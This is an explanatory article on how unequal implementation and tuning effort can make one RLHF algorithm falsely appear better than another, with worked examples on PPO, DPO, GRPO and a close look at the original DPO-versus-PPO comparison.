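# Unequal implementation effort as a confound in comparisons of RLHF algorithms

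## What is compared when one RLHF algorithm is said to beat another?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Several algorithms can do this, and many papers compare them. A typical paper trains one model with a new algorithm and another with an older one, scores both, and reports that the new algorithm did better.

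To compare two RLHF methods, researchers have to write or borrow code for both, choose settings for both and decide how to score the results. If they put more effort into the new method than the old one, that effort may explain the new method's higher score. Statisticians call this a confound, meaning a second factor that varies along with the one under study and could produce the same effect. Unequal effort is hard to detect from a table of scores.

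### From preferences to a trained model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a prompt $x$, it therefore assigns a probability to every possible response $y$. In reinforcement learning, such a rule for acting is called a policy, written $\pi$.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the classic recipe into three steps. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, followed these steps to rebuild an early OpenAI system that summarizes Reddit posts. They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses, here 116,722 summaries written by people. They then trained a reward model on 92,858 preference pairs, each made up of two summaries of the same post and a person's judgment of which is better. The reward model is a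 copy of the SFT model with an extra output layer that gives any response a single score.

The reward model learns from the pairs through an assumption about how people choose, the Bradley–Terry model. It turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a person prefers the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected one $y_r$:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

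A gap of 1 between two responses' scores means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the preference judgments. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps.

In the last step the model itself changes. The aim is to maximize

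$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward for responses that the current policy $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, generates to prompts $x$ drawn from the dataset $D$. The second term is the KL penalty. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a smaller $\beta$, the policy can move further from the reference model to increase its reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from, and because an unconstrained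 policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

Since 2025, many comparisons have used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a close relative of RLHF that replaces the reward model with a check on the answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe the usual checks as fixed rules, such as unit tests for code or a known solution for a mathematics problem. The algorithms carry over almost unchanged, although Lambert notes that many RLVR programs turn off the KL penalty.

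### Proximal policy optimization

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) dates from 2017 and was used in games and robotics before language models. At the start of each round, the current policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch, and the program stores the probability the policy gave each token when generating it.

The reward model then gives the whole response a single score, which the program assigns to the final token. The program also subtracts each token's share of the KL penalty from that token's reward.

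One number for perhaps hundreds of tokens is a crude signal, so PPO trains a second network, the critic (or value function), to predict at each point in a response the reward still to come. Write $V(s_t)$ for the prediction just before token $t$, and $r_t$ for the reward at that token. The surprise that the token brings is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the critic predicted 0.4 before a token and 0.7 after it, and $r_t$ is zero, the surprise is 0.3. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds this surprise to the later ones, giving less weight to those further away. The sum is the token's advantage $A_t$, which measures how much better things went than the critic predicted. The setting λ controls how far back in the response the final reward affects the advantages.

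Finally PPO updates the policy, making tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, but only within limits. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its stored probability. PPO maximizes the average of

$$\begin{cases} A_t \cdot \min(\rho_t,\; 1+\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_t > 0 \\ A_t \cdot \max(\rho_t,\; 1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

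This limit on the ratio is called clipping, and $\varepsilon$ is the clip range. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token's stored probability was 0.10. If the token is good, the expression becomes constant once its probability rises above 0.12, so the token no longer contributes to the gradient. The same happens to a bad token once its probability falls below 0.08. PPO usually makes several passes over the same batch, training the critic at the same time, then discards the batch and samples a new one.

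### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without the rounds. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result: the policy that maximizes the objective is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, this expresses the reward in terms of the policy, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so that term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, and what remains is a loss to minimize on the preference pairs directly:

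$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_c) - g(y_r)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $g(y)$ measures how much more likely a response is under the policy than under the reference model, on a log scale. The loss falls as $g$ for the chosen response increases relative to $g$ for the rejected one. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get larger updates. DPO has no separate reward model, no critic and no sampling during training, so PPO uses data and compute that DPO does not.

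### Methods without a critic

A family of methods between the two samples and scores responses as PPO does but drops the critic. The oldest member, REINFORCE, treats the whole response as one action. It computes the direction to move the parameters to make the response more likely, and multiplies it by $R - b$, where $R$ is the reward minus the KL penalty and $b$ is a baseline, a typical reward to measure against. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average update unchanged and makes individual updates less noisy. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) gives the running average of all rewards so far as a simple choice of baseline.

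REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to each prompt and uses the average reward of the other responses as each one's baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the whole group's average reward from each response's reward. It then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and applies PPO's clipped update.

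Suppose a model answers a mathematics question four times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The group's rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43.

| Response | Reward | Reward minus group mean | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (correct) | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Each of the other three | 0 | −0.25 | −0.33 | −0.58 |

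Every token in the first response gets the same upward push, and every token in the others gets the same downward push. Within one question, the two methods' advantages differ only by a scale factor, but that factor varies between questions. With two right answers out of four, the RLOO advantages would be ±0.67 and the GRPO advantages ±1, so GRPO gives relatively more weight to the question with the lone success. If all four answers are right, or all are wrong, the spread of rewards is zero and the group provides no training signal. Code that doesn't guard against dividing by zero fails in this case.

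Even this calculation has two versions. In *Lecture 4*, his slides on writing such programs, Lambert defines the standard deviation using division by the number of responses. The accompanying code calls a function from the software library PyTorch that by default divides by one fewer. The advantages are then 1.5 and −0.5, about 13% smaller. This difference between the equation and the program is probably harmless, but most such differences are harder to spot.

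### How much there is to get right

A hyperparameter is a setting that the experimenter chooses and the model does not learn. All these methods need a learning rate (the size of each update), a batch size and a length of training. Methods that sample text also need rules for generating it, such as a maximum length. The other hyperparameters differ a lot between methods.

| Method | Networks in use during training | Further settings |
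|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, critic, reference model, reward model | β, clip range ε, passes per batch, GAE λ, the critic's starting point, weight and clipping |
| GRPO | Policy, reference model, reward model or check | β, clip range ε, passes per batch, responses per prompt |
| RLOO | Policy, reference model, reward model or check | β, responses per prompt |
| DPO | Policy, reference model | β |

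Lambert's slides put PPO's four networks at about 56 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters, before counting anything else stored during training. They also give typical ranges for PPO's settings: 0.1 to 0.2 for ε, 0.01 to 0.1 for β, two to six passes per batch, and 256 to 1,024 prompts per batch. The critic needs particular care because it can make early training chaotic if it starts from the SFT model with a random output layer, whereas starting it from the reward model gives sensible early predictions. Ahmadian and colleagues also say that PPO takes niche expertise to tune well.

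There are more ways to get PPO wrong, so a hurried implementation will probably hurt its results more than DPO's. But the number of settings is only a rough guide to how hard an algorithm is to get right. DPO has few, yet Lambert recalls that after its release it took people a while to find the right data and the surprisingly low learning rates it needs.

A run's score also depends partly on its seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the data and the sampling of responses. Repeating the run with other seeds shows how much the score varies by chance. Huang and colleagues trained with four seeds and included the runs that failed.

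### How the models get their scores

In these comparisons, the baseline is the older method that a new method has to beat. This sense of "baseline" is unrelated to the reward baseline in REINFORCE.

The most common measure for chat and summarization is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to an opponent's. It means little unless the judge and opponent are named. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge and a human-written summary as the opponent. The win rate also depends on how ties are counted. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared a DPO model's responses with the preferred responses in a dialogue dataset and reported 55% wins, 21% ties and 24% losses. That is a win rate of 55%, or 65.5% if a tie counts as half a win.

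A cheaper measure is the average score from a reward model. Its zero point is arbitrary, so scores from different reward models are not comparable. PPO also trains to raise the score of one reward model, so evaluating with that same model favours PPO over a method that was not trained against it. Xu and colleagues scored their dialogue models with a reward model that was not used in training.

When answers have a definite form, models can be scored by exact-match accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's final answer equals the reference answer. Programming problems are usually scored by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of the model's k submitted programs works.

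### An algorithm and a program that runs it

The algorithm defined by a paper's equations is an update rule. An implementation is a program that carries out that rule, along with many decisions that the equations leave open. The classic study of the difference, *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), predates RLHF's popularity. It looked at PPO and its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), on simulated walking robots. The standard PPO program contained nine refinements, such as rescaling rewards and lowering the learning rate over time, that the TRPO programs lacked and the PPO paper barely described or left out. Researchers had generally credited PPO's better results to its clipped update.

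Engstrom and colleagues took four of the nine refinements and trained PPO with all 16 combinations of them switched on or off, using five seeds for each and searching for the best learning rate. Three of the four made a marked difference. They then ran PPO without the refinements and TRPO with them. Adding or removing the refinements changed the results more than switching between the algorithms did, and the refinements accounted for most of PPO's lead over TRPO.

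These were robots learning from scratch, and a pretrained language model is an easier starting point, so the effect may not be the same size, but the same kind of problem occurs. Huang and colleagues list more than 20 details that matter for reproducing their one summarization system. For example, many programs use the same token to mark the end of a text and to pad short texts to a common length. Training then ignores both uses, so the model never learns to stop. Another detail is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. If it is left on, a token's probability changes each time it is computed, which corrupts the ratio that PPO clips. Neither error stops the run, so its score is still reported as a result for PPO.

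The line between an algorithm and its implementation is partly a convention. Engstrom and colleagues found that implementation refinements also changed how far PPO moved its policy at each step, which the algorithm itself is supposed to control. Lambert points out that with only one gradient step per batch, the probability ratio between the new and old policies is always 1, so clipping, PPO's defining feature, has no effect. Someone choosing software may reasonably care only about which package works better, but a claim that one algorithm is better needs evidence that the algorithm itself caused the difference.

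Xu and colleagues show how much one algorithm's results can vary with its implementation. On introductory programming problems, their first PPO model reached a pass@5 of 18.0%, well below the 38.6% of the SFT model it started from. With a larger batch and two changes to the procedure, PPO reached 44.4%. A rival method scoring 40% would have beaten the first PPO implementation and lost to the last, and a paper could have reported either result as a comparison of the same two algorithms.

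## How does unequal tuning produce a false winner?

A method's shortfall is the gap between its score in a study and the best score it could reach with good code and settings. Xu and colleagues' last PPO implementation scored 26.4 points higher than their first on the same programming problems, so the first had a shortfall of at least 26.4 points. Every method in every comparison has some shortfall, because nobody can try every setting. When the baseline's shortfall is much larger than the new method's, the new method can falsely appear better.

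### The parts of an observed difference

Each method's score is the best it could reach, minus its shortfall, plus an error due to chance. Write $M$ for the best score and $S$ for the shortfall. Subtracting the baseline's score from the new method's gives

$$\text{observed difference} = (M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{base}}) + (S_{\text{base}} - S_{\text{new}}) + \text{noise}$$

Whether the new algorithm is better depends only on $M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{base}}$, but the experiment measures this difference plus any extra shortfall from tuning the baseline less well. A 3-point lead could mean that the new algorithm is 3 points better and both fell equally short, that the two are equal and the baseline fell 3 points further short, or that the new algorithm is 2 points worse and the baseline fell 5 points further short. The lead alone is not enough to tell these cases apart.

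Repeating the experiment doesn't solve this. More seeds and test questions reduce the noise, but any shortfall caused by the code or settings remains. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) examined methods that blend SFT and reinforcement learning into one stage, as alternatives to the usual SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The paper on one such method, SRFT, used an SFT baseline with a tenth of the learning rate in similar papers, twice the batch size and a different schedule. When Limozin and colleagues retrained the baseline with those settings, it averaged 48.3 on six benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across three seeds. With the similar papers' settings, it averaged 53.8. SRFT's published score of 55.9 is 7.6 points above the first average but only 2.1 above the second. The standard deviation measured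 only the variation between seeds, so it couldn't show that different settings would raise the baseline by 5.5 points.

Even 5.5 is only a lower bound on that shortfall, because further tuning can't prove that none is left. The remaining 2.1 points might shrink if someone tuned the baseline again, or grow if someone tuned SRFT.

Researchers who used reinforcement learning for control ran into this problem earlier. Henderson and colleagues (2018) found that set-up details and the choice of random seeds could change results significantly. Engstrom and colleagues found that refinements outside the algorithm explained most of PPO's lead over TRPO, which is another case of one side having the smaller shortfall.

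### Picking the best of several tries

Papers often report the best run from a hyperparameter search. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), for example, swept the hyperparameters of GRPO, PPO and DPO. Its main text shows the run with the highest reward gain for each algorithm, and an appendix contains the full sweeps. Picking the best run is reasonable, but the expected score of the best run rises with the number of runs.

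Suppose the "new method" and the "baseline" are the same algorithm under two names. A researcher tries 20 randomly chosen configurations (combinations of settings) of the new method and one of the baseline, and reports the best score for each. If scores across configurations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected best score from $n$ tries is $c_n$ standard deviations above the mean. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst, 2018) gives $c_n$ as 1.163 for 5 tries and 1.539 for 10. It is about 1.87 for 20 tries and zero for one. The new method's reported score is therefore expected to be about 3.7 points higher (1.87 × 2), even though the two methods are identical.

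| Tries for the new method | Tries for the baseline | Expected gap (points) | Chance that the new method scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 3.7 | 95% |
| 20 | 5 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 20 | 10 | 0.7 | 67% |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 50% |

The last column doesn't depend on the normal distribution, because each of the 21 tries is equally likely to be the best, and 20 of them belong to the new method.

The first few tries matter most. Going from one try to five adds 2.3 points, and going from five to 20 adds only 1.4 more. A baseline run only once is therefore at a much greater disadvantage than one that got a modest search. Unequal tuning can also make a worse method look better. If the new method's configurations were 2 points worse on average, giving it 20 tries and the baseline one would still put it 1.7 points ahead.

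A real baseline usually starts from published settings, which should be better than randomly drawn ones, so 3.7 points is probably too pessimistic for many papers. But *SIMIT* (2026), which compares ways for vision-language models to improve themselves, found that published settings transferred poorly to other models and benchmarks. It retuned every baseline with the same search budget as its own method.

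The same calculation works on real scores, without assuming a normal distribution. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Card and colleagues, 2019) starts from $F(v)$, the share of configurations that score $v$ or less. If a researcher picks $n$ configurations at random, the chance that all of them score $v$ or less is $F(v)^n$. This gives the distribution of the best score, and so its average, for any $n$ up to the number of runs already completed. Plotting the average against $n$ gives a curve of expected best performance. In the example above, both methods have the same curve, and the false winner comes from reading it at 20 tries for one method and at one try for the other.

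When the methods differ, which one performs better can depend on the tuning budget. Dodge and colleagues trained two text classifiers, a logistic regression and a convolutional neural network, with 50 random configurations each. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy up to about 10 tries, and the network did after that. They found a similar reversal in a published comparison of two ways to use a pretrained language model's representations of words. Keeping the representations fixed was better with a budget of between about six hours and a day, which matched the published conclusion, but fine-tuning them was better with ten days. A claim that one of these methods is better should therefore state the budget.

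The curves are noisy estimates. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that Dodge and colleagues' estimator is biased, with errors that tend to be negative, and derived an unbiased one. The unbiased estimator still has sampling error. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, drew two samples of 25 tries for the same pair of text classifiers. One classifier overtook the other in only one of the two resulting sets of curves. The researchers recommend confidence bands around the curves. Few RLHF studies can do even 25 full training runs per method, so their curves would often have wide bands.

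### What survives a fresh test set

Careful researchers choose a configuration on validation data and report its score on separate test data, but this removes only part of the gap that unequal tuning creates. A configuration can come first on validation data because its settings suit the task or because it was lucky on those questions. Separate test data removes the advantage from luck, but better settings still raise the test score.

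Suppose the standard deviation of 2 points combines real differences between configurations, with a standard deviation of 1.6, and evaluation noise, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Variances add, and 1.6² + 1.2² = 2², so real differences make up 64% of the variance and, on average, 64% of the winner's advantage. Of the 3.7 points gained by picking the best of 20 tries instead of running one, about 2.4 remain on fresh test data and 1.3 disappear.

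Bajgar and colleagues give the general formula for normally distributed scores. The expected gain on test data is $\rho\,\sigma\,c_n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the test scores and $\rho$ is the correlation between validation and test scores. When they changed only the seed, they measured a correlation of 0.10 for an image classifier and 0.18 for a reading-comprehension model. When they varied the reading model's settings, it rose to 0.83. The best seed's advantage on validation data was therefore mostly luck, while most of the advantage from the best settings carried over to test data.

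Their reading model also provides a check on the arithmetic. Its scores across random settings had an interquartile range of 2.9 points, which would imply a standard deviation of about 2.1 if the scores were normally distributed. The formula then predicts a test gain of about 2.1 points from the best of five tries and 3.3 from the best of 20, but the actual gains were 2.0 and 2.2. The prediction for 20 tries was much too high because the scores were skewed, with a longer tail of bad results than of good ones. Real methods also have a maximum score, which a normal distribution lacks. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) found that the best scores from random search follow a different distribution, which depends on the best possible loss and on how many settings effectively matter. So the 3.7 points may well overstate what 20 tries gain in practice, though most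 of the gain from the first few tries seems to be real.

If researchers choose the best run and report its score on the same data, the reported score includes all of the luck that helped that run get chosen. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) shows more generally that the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, and that no estimator of the best option's true average is unbiased in every case.

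A clean test set guards against scores that are high by chance, but it doesn't correct for a badly tuned baseline. The model with the better settings really is better, and someone who needs a model should use it, but researchers shouldn't credit its algorithm for the difference.

### The forms that effort takes

Search is the easiest kind of effort to count, but the same number of tries can leave some methods better tuned than others. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied tuning in pretraining, the stage before SFT. They expect the gap from the best achievable performance after $m$ random tries to be proportional to $m^{-2/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the effective number of hyperparameters. Doubling the tries then cuts the gap to a quarter if only one setting matters, but to 71% if four do. A method with more settings that matter will then usually be further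 from its best after the same search, which makes equal effort harder to define.

The researcher also chooses which values to search. A range of learning rates centred on values that suit the new method may not include the baseline's best value. Such a range could easily miss DPO's unusually low learning rates. Dodge and colleagues note that people choose better ranges for models they understand better, and that past experience with a model is often impossible to measure. That experience can favour an established baseline as easily as a new method.

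Debugging can matter as much as hyperparameter search. Limozin and colleagues found two bugs in software that researchers had used to train SFT baselines. To save memory, such programs split a batch into small pieces and add up the gradients (the directions in which to change the parameters) before making an update. In one configuration of the DeepSpeed library, the update used only the first piece's gradients. The other bug, in the training framework OpenRLHF, averaged the loss within each piece and then across pieces, which gives too much weight to pieces with few tokens. If one piece has 1,000 tokens and an average loss of 1, and another has 100 tokens and an average loss of 2, the buggy code computes a loss of 1.5 instead of about 1.09.

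Training ran normally with both bugs. Fixing them raised the SFT baseline from 48.3 (coincidentally the same as with the low learning rate) to 54.0, close to the 53.8 that an independent program produced. The blended methods ran on software without the DeepSpeed bug, so that bug lowered only the baseline's score. The corrections reversed the original ranking, with SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaging 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 53.2 for the best published blended method.

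Limozin and colleagues' reruns show how easily a competing method can also score too low. They rebuilt LUFFY, one of the blended methods, with its original settings and got 46.3, although its paper reports 50.1. They ran only one seed, but the difference is much larger than the variation they saw between seeds elsewhere. Their headline margin of 3.8 points avoids this problem because it uses the competing methods' published scores.

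Effort also includes compute, which can go toward longer training, larger batches, more sampled responses or trying more configurations. Compute also limits the size of model on which researchers can compare methods. In Lourie and colleagues' pretraining experiments, 7.9% of random configurations came close to the best result for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for a model with 134 million. At those rates, five random tries would include at least one good configuration 34% of the time for the small model and 81% of the time for the larger one. If RLHF behaves similarly, poor tuning will distort comparisons on small models most. That is uncertain, since the experiments covered only pretraining and their largest model had 268 million parameters.

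A researcher can also improve a new method's score without changing the algorithm, by refining the prompt during development or adjusting the scoring program to recognize how that method writes answers. Limozin and colleagues found a related case with Llama-3.1-8B. Earlier papers had used a simplified prompt template because the model reportedly couldn't follow the full one. After correct SFT, it followed the full template without trouble, so poor training had probably caused the earlier difficulty.

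Finally, a method's inventors know what a healthy run looks like, which measurements to watch and which setting to change when something goes wrong. Much of this never appears in a paper, so someone running the method as a baseline has to rediscover it.

### Why the baseline usually gets less

Unequal tuning doesn't require dishonesty. Researchers run a new method for months while developing it, and many of those runs in effect tune it. They often add the baseline late, when they need something to compare the method with.

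Researchers also suspect a bug when the new method scores badly, but not when the baseline does, because a weak baseline is the result they hoped for. Suppose someone runs the baseline once and then, following ordinary engineering practice, keeps adjusting the new method until it wins. If the two methods are identical and each adjustment is a fresh random try, the new method has a 95% chance of winning within 20 tries.

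A baseline's shortfall can spread when later papers reuse its set-up or scores. Several of the papers that Limozin and colleagues examined took their SFT set-up from the LUFFY paper, and one reused its baseline scores. This carried the same error from paper to paper, even though using an established baseline looks more impartial than building a new one.

Bajgar and colleagues add that competition in the field may lead researchers to publish only their best results. Repeated runs cost money that researchers may prefer to spend on tuning, and reviewers tend to reward high scores without insisting on sound statistics. Searching thoroughly for the baseline's best settings is also expensive, and would probably shrink the improvement the paper reports.

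### When the new method gets less

The bias can also run the other way. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) introduced KLQ, a method related to PPO. Like PPO, KLQ alternates between sampling and updating. But instead of using PPO's clipped update, it trains the model to predict, for each possible next token, the future reward after accounting for the KL penalty. The model's probabilities are built into those predictions, so correcting the predictions also changes the policy.

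Brown and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters on Reddit summaries and on dialogue. They built KLQ from TRL, a widely used open-source library, and kept the default settings of its PPO program, which earlier work had optimized for PPO. KLQ still reached about the same reward as PPO, though it lagged slightly at times on dialogue. They expected that tuning might improve KLQ significantly. In the decomposition, $S_{\text{new}}$ may have been larger than $S_{\text{base}}$, in which case the tie understates how well KLQ can perform.

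A tie on PPO's settings is better evidence for KLQ than a tie after a long search on KLQ's side alone would have been. Dodge and colleagues' reasoning about budgets explains why. If a method wins with the smaller tuning budget, giving it more tries can't overturn the result. If it wins with the larger budget, the cause could be the method, the budget or both.

It is less clear how much KLQ lost by borrowing PPO's settings. Brown and colleagues varied the learning rate for both methods and found that the default worked well for each. KLQ was, if anything, less sensitive to the learning rate than PPO. They also varied KLQ's λ, which plays much the same role as in GAE, and the default of 0.95 was at or near the best value. So KLQ probably lost little from these two settings. TRL's PPO program also rescales the advantages in each batch. Brown and colleagues had no equivalent step for KLQ, which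 may have hurt it more.

KLQ won more often than PPO at every KL penalty strength tested, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. But each comparison used only 32 prompts per dataset, and there was too little compute for many repeated runs or large hyperparameter sweeps. Noise could therefore account for some of that lead, and KLQ's best possible score remains unknown.

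## How strong was PPO when DPO was first reported to beat it?

In May 2023 Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks and reported that it matched or beat PPO. The first two tasks used different PPO baselines, and the third had none.

| Task | Starting model | PPO baseline | Tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2-large | An off-the-shelf version and an improved one | Four KL targets for PPO, plus further tuning of unstated extent; four values of β for DPO | DPO had the highest reward at every KL |
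| Reddit summaries | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | A PPO model trained from the same SFT model | None described for PPO; β "not meaningfully" tuned for DPO | Win rates of 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO |
| Dialogue | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | None; the best of 128 sampled responses stood in | Default settings for DPO | DPO similar to or better than the stand-in |

### Film reviews, with the true reward known

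In the first experiment, the model had to continue a film review in a positive tone from its first two to eight tokens. An existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and ranked them with the classifier, which gave six preference pairs per opening. They trained a model with DPO on those pairs. They also trained one PPO model against a reward model fitted to the same pairs, and others directly on the classifier's scores.

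The researchers put real effort into PPO in this experiment. They ran PPO with the true reward both with a library's own settings and with their own changes, which included rescaled rewards, batches of 1,024 samples and further tuning. They used the same changes for PPO with the learned reward. They trained each method several times, varying how far it could move from the reference model, for a total of 22 runs. Every 100 steps, they measured the average true reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved a higher true reward than PPO at any given KL, even when PPO was trained on the true reward.

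A bad reward model therefore can't explain why PPO lost to DPO. PPO's objective is reward minus β times KL, so a policy that maximizes it must have the highest reward available at its KL. Otherwise, another policy with the same KL would score higher. DPO found policies with more reward at the same KL, using the same network, so the PPO runs trained on the true reward must have failed to maximize their own objective.

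The experiment can't show why the PPO runs stopped short. PPO may be bad at finding such policies, or these runs may have had a poor learning rate or a badly trained critic. The reported sweep varied only the KL target, which moves PPO along its reward-KL curve but does little to test whether better settings would raise the whole curve. The experiment is good evidence that DPO optimizes well on a small model with short texts, but weaker evidence about how well PPO can do.

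### Reddit summaries

For summarization, both methods started from an SFT model that the open-source group CarperAI had trained with its library, trlX. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with ones written by people. DPO's summaries won 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always chooses the most likely token. Raising the temperature, which adds randomness, hurt PPO's performance much more than DPO's.

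Rafailov and colleagues also had the two models summarize news articles without further training. DPO's win rate was 36% and PPO's was 26%. This test used the same PPO model, so any handicap from poor tuning affected this result too.

It is hard to judge how well the PPO model was tuned. CarperAI's recipe for this task and model was public in Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, with warnings about what could go wrong. *Implementing RLHF* advised subtracting the reward model's score for the human-written summary from its score for the generated one, because the raw scores varied so much. Rafailov and colleagues don't say whether their PPO model followed this recipe, and they don't list the model's settings.

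They say that they did not meaningfully tune DPO's β, so the result may understate what DPO can do. This is evidence against the simple explanation that inventors tune their own method carefully and neglect the rival. Their appendix does give a β of 0.5 for summaries against a default of 0.1, so somebody picked a value for this task, but nothing suggests a long search. Little tuning on both sides still doesn't make the comparison even, because PPO has more settings to get wrong and so probably fell further short of its best performance.

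The size of the lead also depended on the judge. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 responses. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when the prompt asked for a concise summary, but only 47% of the time with a simpler prompt, which would have put PPO ahead. The researchers used the concise prompt for their main results, which was sensible because it matched people's choices better.

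One rough outside check on this PPO model is how far it improved on the SFT model. People picked the SFT model's summary over PPO's 43% of the time, so PPO's advantage was modest. In *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on the same summarization task with models they had trained themselves. Their PPO models with about 6 billion and 20 billion parameters won more than 70% of comparisons against the SFT models they came from. The raters and starting models differed, and Rafailov and colleagues' 43% rests on only 122 responses, which leaves a margin of error of about nine points either way. Even so, the gap suggests that PPO could probably have done better on this task than it did in the DPO paper.

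### Dialogue, where PPO dropped out

The last experiment used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset of 170,000 conversations, each ending in a preferred and a rejected response. No standard SFT model existed for this dataset, so Rafailov and colleagues made one by training Pythia-2.8B on the preferred responses, then applied DPO.

For PPO, Rafailov and colleagues tried a model that someone else had trained, *ppo_hh_pythia-6B*, which a user called reciprocate had uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face in January 2023. They could not find any prompt or temperature at which it did better than the base Pythia-2.8B, which has less than half as many parameters and no preference training. The upload consists of weights and a tokenizer, with no account of how the model was trained or how to prompt it.

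In its dialogue experiment, *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model* replaced PPO with "best of 128", which samples 128 responses from the SFT model and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The paper called this a rough proxy for PPO, citing its summarization results and the fact that both methods optimize the same reward. DPO matched or beat this proxy with a tiny fraction of the compute per answer, and it was the only computationally efficient method to improve on the dataset's preferred responses.

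Best of 128 is a strong baseline, so this is a good result for DPO, but it is close to worthless as a measurement of PPO. Sampling can only return responses the SFT model already writes occasionally, while PPO changes what the model writes, for better or worse. The argument from the summarization results also carries over any problems PPO had there.

PPO could work on this kind of data, even though one public model had failed. Havrilla and colleagues trained PPO dialogue models on the helpful part of the dataset, at four sizes from 160 million to 20 billion parameters. Human raters preferred them to SFT models of the same size at least 60% of the time. Large batches were critical, and the researchers had to stop training early to keep the models from exploiting the reward model. Their paper came out in December 2023, too late to help the DPO comparison, and the January upload may not have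 been one of their models.

### Why the result spread

For about five months after DPO was published, no prominent model used it. Then *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) applied it to Mistral 7B, a strong new open model. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had rated four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. Training took two to four hours on 16 A100 processors. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, the resulting model scored 7.34, while Meta's Llama 2 Chat, an RLHF model ten times as large, scored 6.86.

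Zephyr, which was trained with DPO, also beat Xwin-LM 7B, one of the few open models trained with PPO, by 7.34 to 6.19. But Xwin-LM started from a different base model, Llama 2, and was trained by a different team, so the scores don't show how much of the difference is due to the algorithm.

A month later Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, used DPO to train Tülu 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They chose DPO because it was simple to implement, and copied Zephyr's data and settings. DPO raised the 70-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval, another benchmark with GPT-4 as judge, from 86.6% to 95.1%. It lowered the model's average across a wider set of tests from 73.8 to 72.1, mostly because the model got much worse at answering questions in several languages. Tülu 2 had no PPO version, so the results showed that DPO worked at scale but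 not whether PPO would have worked better.

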